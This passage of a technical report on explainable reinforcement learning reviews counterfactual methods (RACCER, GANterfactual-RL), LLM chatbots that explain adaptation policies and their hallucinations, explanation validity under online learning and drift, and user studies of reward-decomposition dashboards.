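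### Results on small games

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two small grid games. In one, an agent must line up with a dragon and shoot it while trees and walls grow back in the way. In the other, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid where icy squares make its moves unreliable.

GANterfactual-RL produced a state for every request, but the policy chose the desired action in only 58% of these states in the dragon game and 46% in Frozen Lake. In the dragon game, 24% of the states also broke the rules. RACCER's states were always realistic and always led to the desired action by design, because it moves only by the game's rules and discards any state in which the policy doesn't choose that action. These restrictions meant that RACCER found no answer for about a quarter of the requests in the dragon game and a fifth in Frozen Lake.

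Many of those requests had no answer. When the dragon is in the rightmost column, for instance, a well-trained agent never has a reason to move left. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute 80 of the 123 failures in the dragon game and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake to such cases. Knowing that no answer exists is useful for understanding a policy, but an operator can't tell from an empty result whether that is the case or the search stopped too soon.

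Both methods did worse in some respects on agents with a tenth of the training. In the dragon game, the share of GANterfactual-RL's states that were realistic fell from 76% to 47%. In Frozen Lake, RACCER found answers for 43.5% of requests, down from 80.75%, though Gajcin and Dusparic describe its performance as comparable to before.

A user study with the dragon game compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, using the answers of 121 people. For each of two agents, participants studied ten decisions with counterfactuals from one of the methods, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states. The RACCER group predicted correctly 76.19% of the time, against 70.94% for the GANterfactual-RL group (p = 0.0185). The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either method helped. When participants had to say which agent was cheaper and which was faster, 53.17% of the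 RACCER group and 58.62% of the GANterfactual-RL group chose correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

The user study in *GANterfactual-RL* also had mixed results. The counterfactuals helped participants understand different agents' strategies better but did not help them judge how far to trust each agent, and participants were dissatisfied with the counterfactuals.

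### Moving bikes between five stations

The EARL trial brings these methods closer to self-adaptive systems. Gajcin and colleagues used a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme, with five stations. More people return bikes than rent them at two stations, two others regularly run short, and one is balanced. At each step the policy chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten. The state has 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and each station's stock. The reward is

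R = −100 × bike shortage − 0.01 × bikes moved

so avoiding a single missing bike is worth moving thousands. The policy learned with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly.

Gajcin and colleagues selected 100 of 306 states that occurred while the policy was running. As HIGHLIGHTS does, they chose states with a large gap between the best and worst action. They then applied all four methods.

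| Measure | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with an explanation | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training beforehand | about 50,000 seconds | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 1 millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

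The 99% coverage is for an easier task than the one RACCER was given on the small games, where the results looked much worse. Gajcin and colleagues counted any change of action, because there are too many alternatives to ask for a particular one. With five sources, five destinations and ten possible amounts, the policy can choose among up to 250 actions. A state in which it moves seven bikes instead of eight between the same stations would count. An operator who asks "why didn't you send bikes to station 3?" wants a more specific answer, and the trial doesn't show how often these methods can find one.

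For a state to count as plausible, no station could hold more bikes than its capacity, lend out more than its capacity, or have a shortage as large as its capacity. GANterfactual-RL failed these basic checks 18% of the time. The RACCER variants passed because they take their states from the simulator.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for an operator. Even the original RACCER changed 31% of the features on average, or about 12 of the 38, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. "The policy would have acted differently if these 12 measurements had been different" may be correct, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. An engineer could put the original values back one at a time and check when the policy returns to its original action. Querying the policy takes very little time, but some of the states tested this way would be impossible in practice.

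Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations with users, and say that future work should do so.

### What the waiting times mean for a live system

RACCER and RACCER-Advance suit a review after the event better than live supervision. If the invented web application decides once a minute, it will have made three more decisions by the time RACCER explains one. On SWIM, a new server would already be running by then. RACCER-Advance would finish just within the minute, leaving the operator little time to read the answer and override the decision. Explaining 100 decisions one after another would take RACCER-Advance about an hour and the original RACCER more than five hours. These times come from a simulation with only five stations, and Gajcin and colleagues name scalability in real domains as the main difficulty for the RACCER methods.

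GANterfactual-RL is fast enough for a live dashboard, but it needs hours of training on a lot of data for one fixed version of the policy. The trial used 500,000 records. At one record a minute, the web application would take almost a year to collect that many, though a simulator could supply them much sooner.

The RACCER variants need a simulator. To compare two sequences of actions, the search must start both from the same state, and an operator can't return a live website to its earlier traffic and server load. The bike-sharing simulation couldn't return to an earlier state at first either, so Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function that resets it to any intermediate state, and another that builds the policy's input in the same way during training and explanation.

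This requirement is hard to meet in online learning, because building an accurate simulator requires knowledge about the effects of actions that developers lack at design time. They could learn a simulator from operating data, much as XRL-DINE learns its environment model, but every counterfactual would then be subject to the model's errors. RACCER's 100% for plausibility means only that its states are possible in the simulator. If new servers started instantly in the invented application's simulator, RACCER might report that the application would soon take an action that the real system would never choose.

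### Asking in ordinary language

EARL returns numbers, but an operator is likely to want an explanation in words and to ask follow-up questions. Chat4XAI, a chatbot from the group that developed XRL-DINE, allows this. According to *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems*, earlier dialogue systems required developers to work out possible questions and answers in advance. Chat4XAI instead sends questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT with carefully designed prompts.

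According to Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Leveraging LLMs to eXplain DRL Decisions for Transparent 6G Network Slicing*, Chat4XAI gives the language model the output of XRL-DINE. The language model does not examine the policy's network. A component called the Question Analyzer first uses the language model to determine whether the user is asking about one time step or the policy's general behaviour. Ameur and colleagues warn that it can misclassify a vaguely worded question.

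This input limits which questions the chatbot can answer truthfully. XRL-DINE's output includes the channel values of every action in the recorded state, so the chatbot can use them to explain why the application did not add a server. The output does not include the values at 75 requests per second. If an operator asks how much traffic would have changed the decision, the chatbot can only guess unless another program supplies the answer, and it may word the guess as confidently as the explanation.

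The structure of TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues that also decomposes rewards, can help with this. Its language-model components choose an explanation tool that suits the question, and the tool does the calculation. Another component, the Explainer, receives the question, the tool's results, a description of the tool, guidance on reading its charts, and details of the controlled system. A chatbot with a similar structure could pass the question about traffic to a counterfactual method and put the result into words, though the operator would still have to wait for the search.

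Ameur and colleagues built a chatbot for network slicing, in which an operator divides one physical network into several virtual ones. A learned policy sets the priorities for accepting requests for new slices. The chatbot uses reward decomposition and a description of the network written by experts. Users first state their role, such as AI expert or team leader, and technical users also say whether they want an explanation of one decision or several. With this template, the system does not have to guess as the Question Analyzer does. To make the answers more accurate, the system also asks the chatbot's model several prepared questions before the user's own.

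### When the answer adds its own reasons

Suppose a chatbot receives the channel values for the invented afternoon state, and the operator asks why the application did not add a server. The chatbot might reply, "The application kept its current servers because traffic was about to fall and a new server would have been wasted." The data contain no traffic forecast. The chatbot has supplied a typical reason for not adding servers, which might be a good one for some other system.

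Ameur and colleagues recognise this risk, which they describe as hallucination leading to low-fidelity explanations. The Chat4XAI paper evaluates both fidelity and stability on an example of an adaptive service. Stability broadly means that repeating a question gives a consistent answer. This is useful, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time, such as attributing a decision to falling traffic when that was not the reason.

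Prompt wording can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) also find in *Mind the Prompt* that the quality of language-model explanations depends heavily on the prompt, though they study automated task plans rather than learned policies.

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested LLM explanations of single decisions in Lunar Lander and Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart. Their prompts contained the state, the chosen action, and a score for how much each measurement influenced the choice. The prompts also included the agent's goal, the effects of its actions, and warnings about common mistakes. Human annotators judged the explanations for *soundness* (logical consistency) and *fidelity* (agreement with the influence scores).

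Even with this help, models that reasoned step by step in a single answer often made errors. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision improved the larger models' soundness by 23% and fidelity by 17% on average. For smaller models, further training on example explanations worked better, raising soundness by 58% and fidelity by 52%. The revision procedure also awarded points for fluent language, which makes explanations easier to read but not more accurate.

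These prompts included no values for the actions the agent rejected. If an explanation includes a reason why the agent didn't fire its main engine, the model must have inferred that reason from the description of the game. Such an inference could agree with all the influence scores, so the fidelity test might not detect it.

Readers may not notice false details in an explanation either. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a decision tree to imitate the policy, then gives a language model information from that tree. The resulting explanations helped people predict the agent's actions, but hallucinations were generally unrelated to how well people predicted or how helpful they found an explanation. Participants may have noticed the false details and not minded, or may not have noticed them, and the paper has some evidence for both. Either way, an operator's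 satisfaction with a chatbot is not evidence that its answers are correct. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) notes that people tend to prefer text to graphics whatever their expertise, but that text can lead them to rely on AI too much.

Researchers have therefore started to check explanations against the policy's behaviour. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to write explanations and tests whether readers can use them to predict an agent's decisions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* extracts rules from textual explanations and evaluates the rules. In the invented application, the sentence "It adds a server when responses take longer than 0.8 seconds" becomes a rule that an engineer can test against thousands of logged decisions, and if the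 rule fails half the time, the sentence is wrong.

Such a check works for statements about what the policy does. The claim that the application kept its servers *because* traffic was about to fall is harder to test, since traffic may often have fallen after such decisions even if this had no influence on the policy. An engineer could test such a claim by changing the data and asking again. If the chatbot receives channel values that clearly favour a different explanation and still gives falling traffic as the reason, that reason probably came from the language model.

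## Do the explanations hold while the system is still learning?

A system that learns online keeps changing its policy while it runs, so an explanation that was true of the web application on Monday may be false by Friday. The application also takes some actions only to gain experience, rather than to meet a goal.

### Actions without a reason

Under epsilon-greedy selection, the correct explanation of an exploratory action is that it was chosen at random, but XRL-DINE's sentence template has no wording for this. Suppose the system randomly chooses Remove Server in the invented afternoon state, where No Adaptation has the highest total. The best action for satisfaction differs from the one taken, so XRL-DINE may flag the decision and report that removing a server was currently more important in order to achieve the goal Costs. That would be false, because the policy ranked Remove Server last.

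A program can catch most of these cases by comparing the action taken with the greedy action. If ε is 5% and the application makes 1,440 decisions a day, about 72 are random draws. With three actions, a third of the draws pick the greedy action, which leaves about 48 decisions a day that need the label "random trial".

Policies that choose actions by probability are harder to label. If a policy adds a server 40% of the time in a given state, an explanation can account for the 40%, but there is no further reason why the policy added a server in that state today and not yesterday.

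### What to record

In the worked example near the start of this report, a single update raised the value of adding a server from 6 to 8, above the 7 for lowering the dimmer. An engineer who later uses the current network's values to review the earlier decision to lower the dimmer will take it for a mistake or a random trial, even though it would have been the greedy action at the time.

XRL-DINE avoids part of this problem because the learning algorithm sends it the action values at every step. However, according to Metzger and colleagues, it receives the networks by reference, so it has a link to the live networks rather than a copy. Anything it later calculates about an old state will use the new weights. The replay memory cannot replace a log either, because its events contain no action values.

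A log that supports explanations of past decisions would need at least the following.

| Record for each decision | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The state as the network received it, and the permitted actions | Reconstruct the decision |
| The value of every action in every channel | Compare the actions as the policy estimated them then |
| The action taken, ε, and whether the draw was random | Separate exploration from choice |
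| Version numbers of the network, reward formula and environment model | Show which explanations are comparable |
| The rewards received and the next state | Check the estimates afterwards |

SWIM's five actions and three channels give 15 values per decision, which take up less than 4 megabytes for the 62,000 time steps that Feit and colleagues measured. But these values only cover states that occurred. To find out what the old policy would have done under heavier traffic, an engineer needs the old network. If it had 10,000 weights, saving a copy after every step would take up about 2.5 gigabytes over the same period. Saving one every sixty steps would take up about 41 megabytes, but the nearest copy might differ slightly from the network that made the decision.

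Related tools exist for systems that don't learn by reinforcement. Metzger and colleagues describe work by Reynolds and colleagues, who keep successive versions of a provenance graph, a record of what contributed to each piece of data. Querying these versions can show how a runtime model changed, who changed it and why.

### How settled is a settled policy?

Metzger and colleagues intend XRL-DINE for use after a policy has settled. At one decision a minute, the policy in their SWIM scenario would have taken nearly 16 days to settle, and a policy is likely to make its worst decisions before it settles.

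Only the dashboard's marks for high and low points need the environment model and its large store of data. The charts of channel values show immature estimates early in learning, but those estimates determine the greedy action, so a developer can use the charts to check whether learning is going in the right direction.

Convergence may not last, either. In a simple test environment, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that training stayed on suboptimal policies for long periods and then switched quickly to better ones, so a flat reward curve is weak evidence that learning has finished. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance can also oscillate during learning, so the last policy may not be the best. The performance losses were often moderate but grew with the complexity of the environment. That work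 covers policy-based methods, whereas XRL-DINE's prototype learns action values, but checking for policy changes would be sensible for both. An engineer could keep a fixed set of 500 test states and count how many greedy actions have changed since the day before. Yesterday's explanations probably still apply if 2 actions have changed, but many of them don't if 90 have.

### When the environment drifts

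*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change, or drift, using the example of a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. In virtual drift, the robot meets a new kind of object, but the right response to the old one stays the same. In real drift, touching the old object now brings a punishment. In Metzger and colleagues' example of real drift for SWIM, someone replaces the physical machines behind the virtual servers with less powerful ones that use less energy, so adding a server shortens response times by less than it used to.

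After such a change, the channel values describe the old machines until learning corrects them, but the dashboard displays them as before. How long the correction takes depends on the direction of the error. If the estimate for the action the policy usually takes is too high, each use of that action provides new evidence, but if the estimate for an action it usually rejects is too low, only exploration can correct it.

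Suppose the new machines are faster, and in the invented afternoon state the true value of Add Server rises to 18.0. The policy still estimates 16.8, against 17.0 for No Adaptation. With a learning rate of 0.1, one trial raises the estimate to 16.92 and a second to about 17.03, which is enough to change the greedy action. But if ε is 3% and there are three actions, the application tries Add Server on only 1% of its visits to this state, so two trials take 200 visits on average. If the state occurs ten times a day, the chart will justify the wrong decision for about 20 days. Without exploration, it would do so indefinitely. (This assumes a table of values. A neural network also adjusts its estimates after experience in similar states, which may speed up the correction or spread an error.)

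The replay memory slows learning further. If it holds 50,000 events and gains one a minute, then a week after the change only a fifth of its events involve the new machines, so the policy and the environment model still learn mostly from events that predate the change.

The remedy in the user study is to detect the drift and raise ε. At an ε of 20%, the invented application would take about 192 non-greedy actions a day, so the operator would see many more decisions without a reason just when they have most cause to ask for one. Exploration can also do harm. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) argues that controllers in physical environments must not break safety constraints even briefly while they adapt. On its three benchmarks, existing methods generally failed to meet the constraints while retaining earlier learning.

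Gradual drift is difficult to detect because there is no single moment at which to raise an alarm. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) describes such drift with transition probabilities p_ω(s′ | s, a) whose parameter ω changes smoothly over time. Metzger and colleagues interpret a reward that falls below its previous low point as a sign of an important change that the channel has not yet learned, but an unusually heavy surge in traffic could cause the same drop. Comparing the environment model's predictions with the states that follow would be a more specific test. If the prediction errors grow under familiar traffic, the effects of the actions have probably changed, and the dashboard could mark its charts as possibly out of date.

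Developers can cause a similar problem by adding a new action. The network's first values for it are arbitrary, but the chart would show them in a column like any other. Metzger and colleagues' feature-model-guided exploration sped up learning by 50.6% on average when systems evolved in this way, which shortens the period of unreliable values but doesn't remove it. Printing under each column the number of times the system has tried that action would help readers spot values based on little experience.

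### Policies without action values

Metzger and colleagues write that policy-based methods naturally cope with drift because they choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. This seems too optimistic, since a policy that has learned to take one action 99.9% of the time hardly explores at all. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes current deep reinforcement learning as poorly suited to changing environments because deep learning models mainly rely on a stable distribution of data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the literature on continual reinforcement learning as relatively new and says that one algorithm is unlikely to do well in every environment.

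Still, developers may have good reasons to use a policy-based method, even though XRL-DINE can't explain it. Many systems combine a directly learned policy with learned values. In an *actor-critic* method, one network, the actor, selects actions, while another, the critic, estimates values that guide the actor's training. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split the critic's action values in three steps:

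1. Give the critic one output for each reward channel.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using only that channel's reward.
3. Add the outputs, with their weights, and use the total to improve the actor as before.

They applied this to soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The bonus becomes an extra channel, so the critic's value estimate for varied behaviour appears next to revenue or costs instead of only being included in the total.

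The simplest version learned noticeably worse than ordinary SAC. SAC has two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation, but taking the lower value separately in each channel made the total too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the channel values from the critic with the lower total. They also added a procedure for reconciling channels whose updates to the network's weights conflict. Across eight simulated control tasks, the full version scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

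Because these tasks have continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, a chart with one column per action is impossible. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure each channel's *influence*, which is how much the direction of improvement for the action would change without that channel. Since the total is a weighted sum, their formula simplifies to

influence_c(s) = λ × |w_c| × ‖∇_a Q_c(s, a)‖

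where w_c is the channel's weight, λ is a step size, and the last term measures how steeply the channel's value changes as the action changes. A channel that is worth 100 whatever the agent does has an influence of zero. In an absolute dominance chart, the same channel would fill most of every column.

Influence can also show how a policy develops during training. When a two-legged robot was learning to walk over obstacles, the penalty for falling had the most influence early on, and the reward for moving forward had the most influence as performance improved. The early values for moving forward were near zero, which suggested that the penalty kept the robot standing still. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robots made more forward progress early in training. This tested the explanation, because the change was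 based on the diagnosis and had the expected effect. It also shows that channel values can be useful well before convergence.

The explanations therefore require a critic whose action values train the actor. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between critic and policy is weaker when a method improves its policy from the returns it has received. PPO, which trained the bike-sharing policy in the EARL trial, usually works this way, and its critic normally estimates the value of states, not actions. State values can also be split by channel, but they would show only that the present situation is bad for revenue, not which action would help. Even with SAC, the actor is a separate network that may lag behind the critic, so the critic's values explain how training is shaping the policy better than they explain a particular action.

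### Why did the policy change?

An operator may notice that the application now adds a server where it used to do nothing. If the channel values were logged, an engineer can compute the reward difference explanation for two dates. These invented figures show the value of No Adaptation minus the value of Add Server in the afternoon state.

| Invented date | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
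|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | +0.7 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 1 June | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

The whole change comes from the estimate of user satisfaction. The policy previously estimated that an extra server would lower it and now estimates the opposite. The table doesn't show whether the policy corrected an old mistake or the machines got faster.

To find out which experiences caused such a change, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, trace changes in a PPO policy to individual records. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains on it, then collects a new batch with the updated policy. For each record z in a batch, the method computes

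I(z) = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z)

where θ stands for the network's weights, f is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of adding a server in a given state, and L is PPO's training objective for that record. Each ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the quantity fastest. If the two directions agree, the record pushed the policy towards adding a server, and if they are opposed, it pushed the policy away. The sum runs over all the training steps in the round that used the record.

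In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues followed how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records linked slowing down with good results, whatever the situation. Later, they came mostly from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near convergence, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. The method is therefore most informative while the policy is changing, which is when XRL-DINE is least suitable.

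Hu and colleagues also removed records that appeared to lower the agent's overall return. In six standard environments, the agent then matched ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer training rounds, while removing records at random made learning worse. The scores evidently contain real information, although the percentages are for the best of several filter settings and average only three runs. Because the test measures overall return, it is less direct evidence that the method explains a particular action correctly.

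The explanation covers only one round of training and ignores how earlier experience also determined which situations the agent encountered. Hu and colleagues say their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so an engineer can't conclude that the application would have left its servers unchanged if one traffic surge had never happened.

### Effects that arrive late

In this invented example, a new server takes one minute to start, while lowering the dimmer speeds up responses immediately. The numbers are the satisfaction rewards for each minute after the decision.

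| Invented rewards | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| Lower the dimmer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.41 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the two columns in a dominance chart would be almost the same height. An operator who adds a server and sees slow pages a minute later can't tell from the chart whether the slow pages were expected.

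The policy may also misjudge the delay if the state doesn't include it. MacGlashan and colleagues found such a case in Lunar Lander, where the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. The measurements don't change during the wait, so the critic couldn't learn how close the reward was. Predictions improved markedly once the team added a measurement of how long the craft had been still. For a web application, the equivalent would be the time since a new server began starting up. The team noticed the problem by comparing each channel's predictions with the rewards that followed, a check that could also reveal drift in a running system.

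Metzger and colleagues suggest RUDDER as a remedy for such delays but report no trial of it. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), RUDDER trains a neural network for sequences to predict the total reward of an episode, then divides the predicted total among the states and actions. For example, if the predicted total rises from 40 to 52 when the application adds a server, RUDDER immediately credits that action with the increase of 12. This can greatly speed up learning. In one experiment in *RUDDER* (2018), its learning time stayed between roughly 3,100 and 4,200 as the delay grew from 10 to 50 steps, while the learning time of a standard method that learns from complete episodes rose from about 10,900 to 73,200.

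RUDDER would help a policy learn that new servers are useful, but it probably would not fix the chart, because it moves the credit to the moment of the decision and so removes the information the operator lacks. It also needs episodes with a beginning and an end, so developers would have to divide SWIM's continuous operation into artificial episodes.

Predicting each future step separately fits the operator's question better. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi with limited fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a likely pickup after 4–5 steps and a drop-off after about 9–10. With 9 units, the predictions were that the taxi would probably refuel first and not pick up the passenger until step 18 or later. A single action value for each case would not have shown this change of plan.

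Ruggeri and colleagues call their predictions accurate, and the average errors were tiny. But for actions the policy had rejected, the predicted probability of a drop-off was off by as much as 0.44 on average across ten runs, and comparisons between actions depend on those predictions. These errors were measured after the policy had finished training. The method can in principle update its predictions during online learning, but each prediction builds on the one for a shorter horizon, so predictions for longer horizons may be the last to adjust after a policy change.

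*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the agent's own value estimate into the expected reward for each of the next N steps and one figure for everything after that. The paper proves that this is equivalent to the usual single value. In a value-based system, the advantage over a separately trained explainer is that the explanation shows the same numbers that determine the greedy action.

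### Several systems learning at once

A large application may have more than one learner. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) mentions work that assembles services with two layers of reinforcement learning, and other work that combines several learning agents with game theory. XRL-DINE explains the decisions of a single agent and, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge, does not consider those of other agents.

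Suppose one agent in the web application controls the servers and another controls the dimmer. Whenever traffic rises, the dimmer agent removes the optional content, which keeps responses fast. The server agent then learns that an extra server adds almost nothing to satisfaction. The server agent's chart would be correct, but only as long as the dimmer agent behaves this way. The dimmer agent's chart would show, also correctly, that it has to give up revenue because there are too few servers. An owner who read only one of the charts might change the wrong reward function.

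Each agent is also part of the other's environment. When the dimmer agent changes its policy, there is real drift in the server agent's environment, even if traffic and machines stay the same. The logs therefore need to record every agent's policy version, with timestamps from a common clock, so that an engineer can see whether a sudden change in one agent's values followed an update to another.

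A chart of joint actions would show the trade-off directly. It would need nine columns for two agents with three actions each, but 729 for six such agents. A more practical chart might keep the other agents' current policies fixed and compare one agent's actions by their effect on the whole application's reward channels. It would show the owner that adding a server lets the dimmer go back up, but only if the dimmer agent has already learned to raise it.

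## Do people understand the policy better with these explanations?

An explanation can be correct and up to date and still not help the person who reads it. Only a test with people can show whether it helps, and most researchers don't run one. In their 2022 survey, Milani and colleagues counted user studies in 12 of 49 papers. Three years later, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* counted them in 55 of 238, still just under a quarter.

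In existing tests, reward charts helped people work out what an agent is trying to achieve, but there is much less evidence that people can then predict what it will do.

### Eight questions with the dashboard open

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on 54 people in early 2023. Participants filled out an online questionnaire in the role of a software engineer who wants to understand a learned adaptation policy. The questionnaire introduced SWIM, the policy's three goals, its possible actions with their typical effects, and the dashboard. Participants then answered eight single-choice questions about 21 recorded time steps, including the traffic surge described earlier. They could use the dashboard and reread the introduction at any time. The researchers withheld the reward formula because its weights would have revealed which goal mattered most.

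The questions fell into three groups:

- why the system is in a certain state, which includes telling a real adaptation from a decision to change nothing
- why the policy made a certain decision, how certain it was, and what it might have done instead
- which goals the policy was pursuing, and which goals the alternatives would have served

On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, while random answers would have scored 21%. A third of them got all eight right, and one person got none. The averages were 80% for questions about the system's state, 72% for decisions and their alternatives, and 77% for goals.

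| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 91% | 94% | 61% | 63% | 80% | 69% | 83% |
| Average time (min:sec) | 2:00 | 0:56 | 0:47 | 1:59 | 1:30 | 1:05 | 0:46 | 1:16 |

Questions 4 and 5 had the fewest correct answers, and both were about a decision and its alternatives. This is a weakness for XRL-DINE, because its charts are mainly meant to compare the chosen action with the others.

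Participants averaged 0.67 correct answers per minute, or about a minute and a half per correct answer. Metzger and colleagues misreport this as about two thirds of a minute per correct answer, which is implausible because the average answer, right or wrong, took 77 seconds.

Before the tasks, participants answered control questions about the policy's goals, its actions and the parts of the dashboard. Only 22 of the 54 got all of these right. Those 22 scored 82% on the tasks, which means that the other 32 averaged about 71%. The others may have done this well because the control questions were strict, or because people could find the task answers on the dashboard without fully understanding it.

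Metzger and colleagues call the participants software engineers from academia and industry, but 45% were students, 37% were researchers, and only 11% (six people) worked in industry. Scores did not differ significantly by job, but with six people in one group, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The analysis excludes another 23 people who started the questionnaire but did not finish it. If people who found the dashboard confusing were more likely to give up, the 76% figure is too high.

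After the tasks, participants rated the dashboard using questions from the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard questionnaire about whether people expect a tool to be useful and easy to use. On usefulness, 64% of the answers were positive and 15% negative. On ease of use, 53% were positive and 28% negative, and almost a third of participants had trouble learning to operate the dashboard. The most agreement, 72%, was with the statement that the dashboard would make it easier to do their job, but most participants were students or researchers playing a role, so they were largely guessing about a job they didn't have. A member of the research team had also contacted every participant personally, which may have led some of them to give more favorable ratings.

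### Reading a display is not predicting a policy

All three groups of questions are about the recording, and participants answered them with the dashboard open. No question asks what the policy would do in a situation that participants had not seen. The study therefore measures how well people can find and interpret information on a display. A dashboard must be readable to be useful, but participants could read its charts correctly without learning anything that helps them predict the policy's next decision.

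For example, an engineer can see from the chart for the invented afternoon state that Add Server has the highest revenue value, but not what the application would do if traffic rose by 25%.

The dashboard shows the label "uncertain" when channels conflict, even if the policy clearly prefers one action. If the answer key for the questions about certainty follows these labels, a participant could score a point for wrongly calling the policy uncertain.

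The study also didn't test whether XRL-DINE directs engineers to the right decisions to examine, which is the purpose of combining reward charts with interestingness elements. Metzger and colleagues chose the 21 time steps and fixed both thresholds at their default values. In practice, an engineer would face thousands of time steps and have to decide which flags to follow up.

### Was a comparison group impossible?

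This study had no group without XRL-DINE. Metzger and colleagues argue that including one would have been unfair because engineers cannot understand a deep reinforcement learning policy without additional support. They argue that people without the dashboard could only have guessed, so the comparison would have measured only "the degree of unfairness".

This argument depends on an assumption that a comparison group would have tested. Participants could probably answer some of the questions without any explanation of the policy. A list of the actions taken is enough to tell a real adaptation from a decision to change nothing. Participants could answer other questions from general knowledge. The introduction listed the typical effects of each action, so a participant could work out that removing a server supports the goal of low costs.

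The same reasoning could also mislead people. In the recorded scenario, the revenue channel favoured adding a server, but many people would guess that the reason was user satisfaction. Background knowledge could raise the score on some questions and lower it on others. The 21% score for random answers accounts for neither effect.

The comparison would have been fair if the control group had used the same dashboard, with the measurements, rewards and actions but without the DINEs. This would not have been hard to arrange, and researchers had already run similar tests. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people watched agents play the video game Amidar with or without explanations, then predicted from 36 still images how well the agents would do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement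 Learning* (2025) recommends a "No Explanation" condition in every study, to check whether people perform close to random or are biased in certain cases.

For the 2024 journal version of their paper, Metzger and colleagues studied 73 software engineers in two groups, only one of which used XRL-DINE. They also asked participants how confident they were in their answers and analysed how they used the dashboard. The abstract doesn't give the difference between the groups. The 76% comes from the earlier version, so it shows that people can answer the questions with the dashboard, but not how many they could have answered without it.

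### Reward bars in a strategy game

An older experiment on reward charts did have a control group. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chose one of four areas to attack. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. Its reward had six channels, such as damage to enemy forts and to friendly forts.

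The control group saw the game, the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw reward bars instead, with one bar per channel for each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

The session lasted two hours and covered 14 decisions. For each one, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with the explanation for their group. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts.

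People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). These effects are modest. Judging by the published test statistics, seeing reward bars accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. Anderson and colleagues report that only the combination was significantly better than no explanation, so the evidence for reward bars alone is weaker than it appears from the p-value of 0.012.

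Some of the improvement may only reflect participants repeating wording they had been given. Participants received 25% for each of four basic concepts, one of which was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen reward bars, which the researchers had introduced to them as the AI's prediction of its future score.

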